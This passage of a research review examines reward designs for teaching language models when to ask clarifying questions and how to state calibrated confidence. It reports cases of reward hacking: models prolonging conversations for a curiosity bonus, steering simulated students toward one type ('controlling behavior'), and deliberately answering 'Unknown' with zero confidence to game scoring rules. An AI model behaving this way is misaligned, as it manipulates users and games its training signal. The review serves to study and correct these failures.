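Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested whether rewarding the outcome is enough to teach a model how many questions to ask. They used shopping conversations in which a customer refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model has to work out which one. It gets a list of possible items and can ask up to three questions about features such as the brand or the position in the shop. The reward is 1 point for a right choice and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question.

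Without any training for this task, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than it would have if it had never asked a question. It asked in 52% of the cases where only one item was possible and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its apparent questions were offers, such as asking whether the customer needed anything else. In one set of conversations, 368 of its first replies counted as questions, but only six asked which item the customer meant. This fits the suspicion that assistants have learned to end replies with a question more than to ask for information they need.

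The researchers then trained the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and always asked the most useful next question. Starting from this model, they ran two standard reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, five times each. They also tested their own method, BACE. The table gives the average reward and how often each version both asked the right number of questions and chose the right item.

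| | Imitation | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, all cases | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |
| Cases needing two questions | 86% | 66% | 62% | 85% |
| Cases needing three or more | 48% | 25% | 20% | 56% |

The reward favored asking another question when two items remained possible. A guess is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while a question that identifies the right item earns 0.9. Yet the model in one GRPO run stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more.

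That run accounts for most of GRPO's lower average. The other four averaged about 0.937, practically the same as imitation. But the spread of the results is small enough to show that all five runs asked the right number of questions less often than the imitation-trained model in the hardest cases. There were only 48 such cases, and asking questions could not settle some of them. The paper's figures for a smaller set of conversations also imply that one GRPO run never asked a question in that set, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that every run kept asking.

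Khebour and Krishnaswamy blame GRPO's practice of giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. If the model asks one useful question and one redundant one, training reinforces or discourages both equally. They also argue that using the same model to decide when to ask and to write the question causes problems, because correcting a bad decision also changes how the model writes.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them separately. ArCHer estimates the value of each turn and still fell behind imitation, so the lack of credit for individual turns can't be the only cause. ArCHer was also still improving when training ended. Another possible cause is that only about 9% of the cases used for reinforcement learning needed more than one question, so a model that learned to stop after one would usually have been right to do so. The imitation training had included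 thousands of extra cases that needed more than one.

BACE moves the choice between asking and answering to a second, smaller set of trained parameters. The imitation-trained model stays fixed and writes both a question and an answer at each turn. The second set of parameters then selects one, using a running list of the items that the customer's responses haven't ruled out. Reinforcement learning trains only these parameters, so it can't damage the model's ability to write questions. All five runs ended with almost identical behaviour, and over 99% of their decisions followed the rule of asking another question while more than one item was possible.

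BACE's success shows that rewarding outcomes can work on the same conversations where GRPO and ArCHer struggled. But BACE solves an easier problem, because the program counts the remaining items and the model only has to learn what the count means. When someone wants help with a difficult email, there is no list of possible intentions to eliminate. A reward that covers several turns may therefore be necessary to teach a model to ask good questions, but it isn't enough.

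### Users who always answer

The simulated users in these experiments know what they want, answer whatever the model asks, and never leave out of annoyance. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's customer is a script that gives the exact truth about one feature at a time. Wu and colleagues tried to make their simulated user more realistic by telling it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes, but it still had a finished article or solution to guide its answers.

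A model can also adapt to the habits of one simulated user. When Andukuri and colleagues used Mistral 7B in place of the Roleplayer from training, the win rate after two rounds fell from 72% to 65%, and with Gemma 7B it never exceeded 62%. The trained model still beat the original with both, so the skill partly carried over. Berant and colleagues found similar results when they replaced their simulated user with a smaller model. These checks are useful, but a cooperative language model is probably more similar to another language model than to an impatient person.

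Simulations may also understate the value of questions. A simulated user with a fixed goal can only reveal that goal, whereas a real person may work out what they want while answering. The participant who credited CollabLLM with raising new ideas got a benefit that a comparison with a finished target article would not measure.

The penalty for asking a question is the weakest part of the simulations, because the researchers chose its size. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's reward, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. In Berant and colleagues' reward, it must raise accuracy by more than 0, 2 or 20 points, depending on the setting. A model could maximize any of these rewards and still ask too much or too little for the people who use it. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring the penalty from users' preferences or feedback, but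 leave this to future work. Ratings given straight after a question would be a poor source for such an estimate, since they would bring back the single-turn scoring that these methods were meant to replace.

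## Experiments that reward curiosity about the user

When the only reward comes at the end of a conversation, a model gets little guidance on which of its questions helped. Some researchers therefore add a reward at each turn for what the model has just learned about the user. They call this reward intrinsic because it comes from learning rather than from completing the task. Such rewards have helped models adapt to simulated users and ask more useful questions, but they do less to teach a model when to ask. A badly chosen reward can also teach a model to steer users instead of learning about them.

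### Curiosity in games

The idea comes from research on programs that learn by trial and error to play games or control robots. If the only reward lies at the end of a long maze, a program that moves at random may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from. Researchers can therefore also reward the program for encountering things it can't yet predict.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, measured this by prediction error. Before each step, part of the program predicts what the next state of the game will be. The program then earns:

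intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two states, and η scales the reward. The agent gets almost no reward in a familiar corridor, because it is easy to predict, and more in a new room.

Noise is a problem for this kind of reward. A program watching a television that shows only static can never predict the next picture, so it would earn a reward for as long as it kept watching. Pathak and colleagues therefore had the program predict a condensed description of each state instead of the picture itself. To learn this description, they trained a network to infer the program's action from the states before and after it. Leaves moving in a breeze don't help the network infer the action, so the description tends to omit them.

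In one test, the program had to find a vest in nine connected rooms of the game Doom, and the game rewarded it only for finding the vest. Starting 270 steps away, a program without curiosity never learned to reach the vest, while the curious program learned to reach it every time, even when static covered 40% of its view. With no reward from the game, another curious program got through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because dying cut it off from new scenery.

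In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs on curiosity alone in 54 game-like environments, and the programs did surprisingly well. The researchers also showed that rewarding prediction error has limits where the environment behaves randomly.

A user is unpredictable in much the same way. A model can't predict the reply to "What's your favourite number?", so a reward for prediction error would encourage it to ask. Pathak and colleagues' remedy wouldn't help, because it filters out only what the program's actions don't affect, and the model's question affects the reply.

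An alternative is to reward information gain, or how much an observation changes the program's beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, gave a program a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work and used this reward:

total reward = task reward + η × KL(belief after ‖ belief before)

This is the same divergence that appears in the RLHF objective, but here it rewards the program for updating its beliefs. If two possibilities seem equally likely and an observation raises the probability of one to 90%, the information gain is 0.53 bits. The program soon stops getting a reward for watching static, because once it has learned that static is random, seeing more of it doesn't change its beliefs.

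Houthooft and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, with a reward only for success. Programs that explored at random almost never succeeded, and the curious ones did much better. Houthooft and colleagues had to approximate information gain because it is hard to calculate exactly. On Pathak and colleagues' Doom task, a program using Houthooft and colleagues' method averaged 46%, though it also used a different learning algorithm from the program that reached 100%.

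Rewarding information gain doesn't solve the favourite-number problem either, because the reply does give the model information about the user. Anyone designing a curiosity reward for dialogue therefore has to specify what is worth learning.

### Curiosity about the model's own text

Some language model developers use "curiosity" to mean a reward unrelated to the user. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) add such a reward to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They observe that models trained with RLVR often explore poorly and settle too early on a narrow range of responses. These models also tend to remain confident whether or not their answers are right.

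Part of the bonus depends on the perplexity of the model's response, which is high when the response contains words the model considered unlikely. The bonus is meant to encourage varied attempts at a problem that already contains all the information needed to solve it.

A bonus like this could make any rare behaviour a little more common, including asking a question. But it would favour an unusual proof or an odd turn of phrase just as much, and a program that checks the final answer would still add no reward for the question. More diverse output after such training is therefore not evidence that a model asks users more questions.

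### Learning what kind of user it has

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reward a model for learning the user's type, such as whether a student prefers stories or hands-on exercises. The model has to infer the type from the conversation.

The CURIO method trains a dialogue model in conversations with a simulated user whose type stays the same throughout. A reward model scores the whole conversation at the end, as in multi-turn RLHF. After each of the user's replies, a separate "user model" uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to each possible type. The dialogue model gets an extra reward if its last message helped the user model identify the true type.

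CURIO therefore rewards the dialogue model for drawing out evidence that a separate user model can use to update its belief. It doesn't measure what the dialogue model is unsure about.

Suppose the user model assigns the user's true type a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first reply and 0.9 after the second. The third reply reveals nothing new, so the probability stays at 0.9. The table shows the values of three possible rewards in this case.

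| Reward | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Level of the probability | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change in its logarithm | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0 |

If the reward is the change in probability at each turn, the rewards add up to 0.4, the difference between the final probability and the first, however many turns the model takes. If the reward is the probability itself, every extra turn adds another 0.9, even if the model learns nothing. Wan and colleagues' model did prolong its conversations when they trained it with this second reward.

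The logarithmic version also depends only on the starting and ending probabilities, but it gives a much larger reward for correcting a serious mistake. Raising the probability of the true type from 0.01 to 0.1 gives a reward of 2.3, compared with 0.59 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the plain version, the same two improvements give 0.09 and 0.4. This could matter for unusual users, since Wan and colleagues point out that some groups are more common in the training data and that models tend to behave in ways that suit the majority.

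### Results with simulated users

In the first of two experiments, the model played a health advisor who talks to a user and then recommends an exercise strategy. The user's profile determined which strategy was right, and the task reward depended on recommending it. After fine-tuning, the model succeeded 54% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5%, and the best curiosity reward raised it to 87.5%.

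Wan and colleagues suggest that the model trained without the curiosity reward had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, which failed with new users. They argue that the model trained with the reward had learned to ask questions that distinguish one type of user from another.

In the second experiment, the model taught a topic to a simulated student. Gemini compared the model's conversations with those of a model trained by ordinary multi-turn RLHF, and judged which conversation was better adapted to the student and which was better overall. A 50% win rate would mean that the two models did equally well.

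| Curiosity reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Change in its logarithm | 74% | 57.5% |

Both rewards made the model adapt better to the student. The plain version made the conversation somewhat worse, while the logarithmic version improved it.

Since the students were simulated and the judge was an AI, these results don't show that a real student would learn more or enjoy the lesson more. They also don't show how often the models asked questions. A teacher can find out that a student likes stories by telling one and watching the reaction, and a model rewarded for knowing the student's type would get the same reward for learning it this way as for asking.

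### Easier learning or a different goal

A reward for a change in belief is an example of potential-based shaping, an older technique for speeding up reinforcement learning. The designer attaches a number, called the potential, to every state that the program can be in. Here the potential Φ is the probability of the user's true type, or its logarithm. Each turn then earns an extra:

γ × Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)

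The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and we can set it to 1 for short conversations. According to a well-known theorem, adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policy is best. Wan and colleagues therefore expect these rewards only to make a good policy easier to learn. If so, shaping can't make a question worth asking if it isn't already worth asking under the task reward alone.

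This may seem to conflict with the earlier example, in which the model gained 0.4 by learning about the user. Suppose the user's type hardly matters to the task, so answering immediately scores 0.60 and asking first scores 0.55. If asking also raises the probability the model assigns to the true type from 0.5 to 0.9, that adds 0.4, and the model that asks gets 0.95 in total, compared with 0.60 for answering immediately.

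The theorem avoids this by requiring the potential to be the same, usually zero, at the end of every conversation. The last step then removes whatever potential has built up. A model that answers at once loses the 0.5 it started with, and a model that asks gains 0.4 and then loses 0.9, so both change by −0.5 in total. Answering at once is still better by 0.05. This also holds with the KL penalty in RLHF, because adding the same amount to every conversation's reward leaves the reweighted probabilities unchanged.

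The effect depends on whether the developer subtracts the potential at the last step. If so, the reward is only an aid to learning. Otherwise, it is a bonus for knowing the user by the end, and a large enough bonus will make the model ask more questions than the task justifies.

Which of these a developer needs depends on what is wrong with the task reward. If raters undervalue questions, an aid to learning won't help, because the best policy under their scores is still to answer without asking. In the exercise task, the model couldn't reliably recommend the right strategy without learning about the user, so the task reward already favoured asking. It makes sense that a further reward for learning about the user helped the model learn to ask. The reward in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task also favoured a second question, but two standard methods made the model worse at asking one.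 A shaping reward might have prevented this, but they didn't try one.

In practice, training doesn't reach the best policy, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different models. The plain and logarithmic rewards are both changes in a potential, but the models trained with them differed by 17 percentage points in conversation quality.

### Steering users towards a type

The rewards described so far require the developer to know each user's true type. Without that label, the obvious substitute is to reward certainty about the type. The user model's belief starts out spread over several types, and the dialogue model's reward at each turn is the fall in entropy, which measures how spread out the belief is.

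However, a user model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a student prefers stories, but the teacher keeps talking about hands-on exercises and the student goes along with it. The user model, which initially gave each preference a probability of 50%, now gives hands-on exercises 90%. Entropy has fallen by 0.53 bits, as much as if it had given stories 90%. A reward for the change in accuracy would instead be −0.4, because the probability of the student's true type has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

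In Wan and colleagues' teaching experiment, models trained to increase certainty did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one conversation, the student said they preferred storytelling, but the teacher model insisted on the hands-on style. The researchers call this "controlling behavior" and think the model was trying to get the user model to classify the student as one particular type.

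Information gain has the same weakness if the model being trained can mislead the user model, because it rewards any change in belief, including one away from the truth. The problem also arises without curiosity rewards. The model trained by ordinary multi-turn RLHF, with a reward model that ignored the student's type, came to teach through "role-playing video", which scored highly even though none of the students preferred that style.

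Wan and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy solved the problem. Accuracy is easy to reward with simulated users because the researchers choose the users' types. With real people, a developer would have to find out their types, perhaps with a questionnaire. Some people's preferences would also change during the conversation or fit none of the types.

### Rewarding each missing detail

Zhang and colleagues, who found that assistants rarely ask about vague queries, avoid fixed types. Their method, DialogGRPO, rewards a model for recovering the particular details that a vague query leaves out. Before training starts, they map out many possible conversations:

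1. For each vague query, another model (GLM-5.1) sees what is missing and proposes several questions.
2. A simulated user answers each question, and a program records which missing details the answer reveals.
3. The process repeats from each new point, and conversations that have revealed the same details merge into one.
4. Each question receives a score for what it revealed at once, plus a score for the answers it could lead to.

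The immediate score grows with the number of new details, up to a limit. The later score averages over several possible continuations, each scored by the quality of its final answer minus a small penalty for each turn. The model then learns to imitate the proposed questions, with more weight on those that scored above the others at the same point. The model doesn't see the missing details, and training doesn't require running a simulated user.

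Suppose the query is "Palo Alto Japanese food" and each new detail earns a reward of 0.1. Asking about the occasion and the budget together reveals two details and earns 0.2, while asking about the neighbourhood reveals one and earns 0.1. If the answers that follow are worth 0.65 on average after the first question and 0.70 after the second, the first question still has the higher total, 0.85 to 0.80. The immediate reward can therefore change which question is best, unlike a shaping reward that is cancelled at the last step.

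The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question before answering. "Intent-vague" queries omit what the user wants done, and "fully vague" ones also omit details about how to do it.

| Version | Intent-vague queries | Fully vague queries | Complete queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask when necessary | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the highest-scoring conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
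| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

This is by far the best separation between vague and complete queries in any of the experiments on clarifying questions. Most of it came from imitating the highest-scoring conversations. The version trained only that way asked questions on more than 80% of vague queries and 6.4% of complete ones. Those conversations were selected using the reward, but weighting individual questions by their scores raised the rate on vague queries by only about six percentage points.

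Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation for the low rate on complete queries. They argue that when every possible question would reveal little, comparing them discourages the model from asking. Their formula doesn't seem to have this effect, because it gives every proposed question a positive weight. If all the questions are equally poor, training still teaches the model to imitate them all. A more likely explanation is that the mapped conversations contain no more questions once nothing is missing.

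Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward removed. They scored the final answer on how well it covered the user's full request without adding to it, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Reward | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully vague | Details per question, intent-vague | Details per question, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
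| Only the immediate gain | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Only the later value | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The immediate gain, which corresponds to curiosity, mainly helped the model collect more details with each question. The later value mattered more for the quality of the final answer. A model trained on the later value alone almost matched the full method on fully vague queries.

Better questions also can't explain all of the improvement in answers. After training, coverage on complete queries rose from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the model almost never asked questions there. Coverage on intent-vague queries rose about as much, from 0.49 to 0.64. Training seems to have taught the model to write answers that score higher on coverage, perhaps by keeping closer to what the user had requested.

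The increase in asking questions transferred only partly to other tasks. On AmbigQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%. Google's Gemma, trained the same way, reached 34.4%. On MultiWOZ, where an assistant completes tasks for a user, Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7% and Gemma's from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 succeeded 39.9% of the time without this training, but success on MultiWOZ also depends on abilities other than asking questions.

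The researchers created vague requests by removing details from queries, and the results look very different from short factual questions. The model may therefore have learned to recognise the style of the edited queries as well as the missing information.

### Learning about the answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question for what it reveals about the correct answer. Their method is called CIGAsk, and its main reward is "counterfactual information gain":

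gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without it)

Both probabilities come from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. STaR-GATE used a similar score to pick the best conversations, while CIGAsk scores each question separately.

In one example, a user asked about a company's "operating loss carryforward", a tax item that a table lists separately for 2018 and 2019, and meant the 2019 figure. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and then gave the right figure.

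If the reply "2019" raised the probability of the right figure from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain would be log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers multiply the gain by 0.3, so the reward for this question would be about 0.42. The request for more context would receive almost no reward, because the user's reply added nothing. A question about the user's favourite number would receive no reward, whereas a general reward for information could encourage it.

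This reward can't teach a model to ask questions if the model never asks any during training, and it doesn't directly penalize failing to ask. Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward, based on labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking at least once about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets no bonus for answering one directly. The final answer also earns a reward based on how many words it shares with the correct one.

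Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The answer scores in the results table measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards added to the answer score | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Answer score, all requests | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and ambiguity bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
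| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

Rewarding information gain alone raised the rate of asking on ambiguous requests from 9% to 17%. The ambiguity bonus had a far larger effect, as expected, since it directly rewards the model for asking when human labels indicate that it should. These results support the view that models rarely ask questions because their usual training does little to reward it. They are less encouraging about curiosity as a remedy, because the model trained with only the information-gain reward still didn't ask about most ambiguous requests.

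Information gain improved the quality of the questions more than the bonus did. The model trained on information gain alone asked about a quarter as often on ambiguous requests as the one trained on the bonus alone, but its overall answer score was almost as high. The contrast was sharper in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. When trained with the bonus but without information gain, it asked about as often as the full version, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

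The bonus also improved the form of the questions. Without it, the model's attempted questions failed about twice as often. Sometimes the model wrote a plausible reply to its own question, and sometimes it only restated the request.

The model asks questions on 26% of clear requests, and only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, about six in ten of its questions would go to people whose request was already clear. The reward may encourage some of these questions. It subtracts 0.3 for a question about a clear request, but adds up to 0.6 for information gain if the reply makes the right answer much more probable, although the researchers then rescale the two kinds of reward separately. A simulated user who knows exactly what is wanted could well give such a reply by restating the request more precisely.

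Hints from the simulated user may also have inflated the results on AmbigNQ, a set of mostly ambiguous factual questions. CIGAsk got 51% of them exactly right, compared with 11% after fine-tuning alone. On a separate set of real Google questions, which the model had to answer without asking anything, its answers overlapped with the correct ones by only about 26%. Knowing what the user means shouldn't give the model facts it lacks, so some of the simulated user's replies may have helped it guess the answer. But the two sets of questions differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

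When the model was free to ask clarifying questions, it did so for 9% of the Google questions and 6% of the trivia quiz questions. Li and colleagues interpret this as restraint. That seems right for the quiz, but many of the Google questions are ambiguous, and the model may have asked about too few of them.

### Where the first questions come from

Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations containing clarifications, but in tests it still never asked a question. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, imitation alone raised the rate of asking questions above 80%. The two studies used different models and examples, and Zhang and colleagues mapped out conversations from over 4,000 queries, so a model may need more examples, or examples with more questions, to learn to ask.

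Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 87%. Since it can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, the fine-tuned model presumably asked occasionally during training, when the researchers sampled several varied responses to each request, and the rewards strengthened those rare attempts. If so, a test that shows no questions doesn't prove that fine-tuning had no effect.

Keeping the scoring model fixed also matters. Li and colleagues repeated the training using the current model, instead of the frozen copy, to calculate the information gain. The resulting model asked questions on 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% with the frozen copy, and its overall answer score was 0.607 instead of 0.795. They argue that the reward drifts when the model being trained also calculates it. The comparison fits this explanation, but all the reported results come from single training runs,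 and reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs.

### What a curious model might ask for

A model rewarded for learning about people may ask for information they would rather keep private. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to make an assistant request personal information that a task doesn't need. Their own reward gives credit only for details in the user's full request, which limits the risk. They still recommend that developers restrict what an assistant may ask for, review questions about sensitive topics and give users a clear way to decline.

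CIGAsk has a similar safeguard, since a reply gets no reward unless it makes the correct answer more likely. The safeguard is weaker when the reward is for identifying the user's type. If age or income helped to reveal the type, the model would be rewarded for asking about them, even if a question about the task would have worked just as well.

None of these rewards depends on how the user feels about being asked questions. Zhang and colleagues consider their results an upper limit for people less cooperative than their simulated user. A developer could penalize sensitive questions, but would have to decide which questions are sensitive and for whom.

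The labels used for the ambiguity bonus reflect what the annotators considered ambiguous, and Li and colleagues caution that groups of users who phrase things differently may get different treatment. The model could ask an unnecessary question every time someone uses a phrase that is clear within their group but ambiguous to the annotators.

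## Experiments that reward accurate statements of confidence

When neither the user nor the model can supply a missing fact, the model needs to convey how sure it is. Several research groups have trained models to do this by scoring the stated confidence as well as the answer. On questions with known answers, this training can make confidence much more accurate, usually with only a small reduction in correct answers. But most of these models give their confidence as a number, so the results are weaker evidence about the hedges people see in ordinary conversation.

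### Scores that make honesty pay

A penalty equal to the gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) encourages exaggeration. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the gap averages 0.48 when it states 60% but only 0.40 when it states 100%.

Squaring the gap solves the problem. Stating 60% now costs 0.24 on average, and stating 100% costs 0.40. In general:

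average penalty = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. This squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true confidence earns the best expected score.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It gives log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it penalizes extreme errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, whose penalty grows without limit as q approaches 100%.

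### Adding the Brier score to right-or-wrong marking

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual mark of 1 or 0. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

A model with a 60% chance of being right that states 60% earns 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or −1, which averages 0.20. For any p and q:

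average reward = p² − (q − p)²

A model that accurately states its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p². Raising that probability from 60% to 70% raises the highest possible average reward from 0.36 to 0.49, so training still rewards accuracy. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the average reward is p whatever confidence the model states.

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and on a set of 15,000 maths problems. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often lack evidence. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

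To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence. For each group they calculated the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The table compares RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training (RLVR). "Other tasks" are question sets not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
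|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Untrained, tested on maths | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR on maths | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR on maths | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the trained tasks. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. The RLVR model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

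In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration only on tasks the model was not trained on, so their conclusion that it harms calibration is too broad. On the trained tasks, calibration error fell, presumably because accuracy rose towards the high confidence that the model already stated.

Changing the reward reduced error much more than changing the instructions. Telling the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A separate model trained to predict when the RLVR model was right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and equally well on maths. A developer could leave the dialogue model unchanged and show users the second model's estimate, but would have to run both models.

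RLCR's error on other tasks is still high. When Damani and colleagues sampled the trained model repeatedly on the same question, it sometimes stated high confidence in several incompatible answers.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success loses 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this happens in practice. When they trained a small Qwen model on four sets of maths and reading questions with the Brier score or the logarithmic rule as the only reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four.

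Adding a point for each right answer doesn't always stop a model from giving up on hard questions. If the Brier penalty is twice as large as in RLCR, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p × (2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model scores higher by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. With the logarithmic rule plus one point for a right answer, it scores higher by giving up when p is below about 0.65.

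The table shows accuracy on Tan and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, in which some questions lack the paragraphs they depend on.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right or wrong, with doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right or wrong, with logarithmic rule | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The two faulty rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to questions that they could sometimes have answered, a response that could be mistaken for humility.

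Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid this problem, and their proof connects RLCR to Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme, in which the penalty for an error depends on a confidence threshold. If a grader applies that scheme at every threshold from 0 to 1, a model that states 60% confidence answers wherever the threshold is below 60% and abstains elsewhere. The RLCR reward is exactly the average of the model's marks, with more weight on the lower thresholds. RLCR therefore rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, whereas a single threshold only rewards it for judging whether its chance of being correct is above or below that threshold.

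Training may still miss the best policy. Another reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, also passes Tan and colleagues' theoretical test but lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 points on one set of maths problems.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

One way to protect accuracy is to train a model's confidence scores without training its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer a trivia question and then give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence score, using the logarithmic rule with a cap to avoid infinite penalties. Because the reward can't influence the answer, training can't teach the model to answer wrongly for a higher reward.

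Before training, the model mostly stated confidence scores of 8 or higher. Training cut its calibration error on trivia from 0.35 to 0.02 and left its accuracy at 63%. The trained model gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 86% of the time, up from 59%. Without further training, its calibration error also fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the error stayed at about 0.29, although the scores separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

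Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost when a reward does train the answers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report that RLCR loses more accuracy than Damani and colleagues found. They propose a method in which the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning. They penalize any difference between the model's confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning when the answer is right, and penalize confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

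The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests, with calibration error in brackets.

| Model | RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | 56.5% (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | 66.1% (0.15) |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | 56.7% (0.25) |

RLCR lowered Llama's accuracy by more than seven points, compared with 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B in Damani and colleagues' maths experiment. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen model was less accurate after RLCR than after right-or-wrong training on nine of ten groups of questions, but never by much more than two points.

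The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and Lee included three small sets of competition problems, which are harder than most of the problems Damani and colleagues used. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, its expected reward is p² under RLCR and p under ordinary marking, so RLCR rewards progress on hard problems less. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's. The choice of tests can't be the whole explanation, because the loss of accuracy also varied greatly between models on the same tests. On tasks outside maths, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR for two of Lee and Lee's three models.

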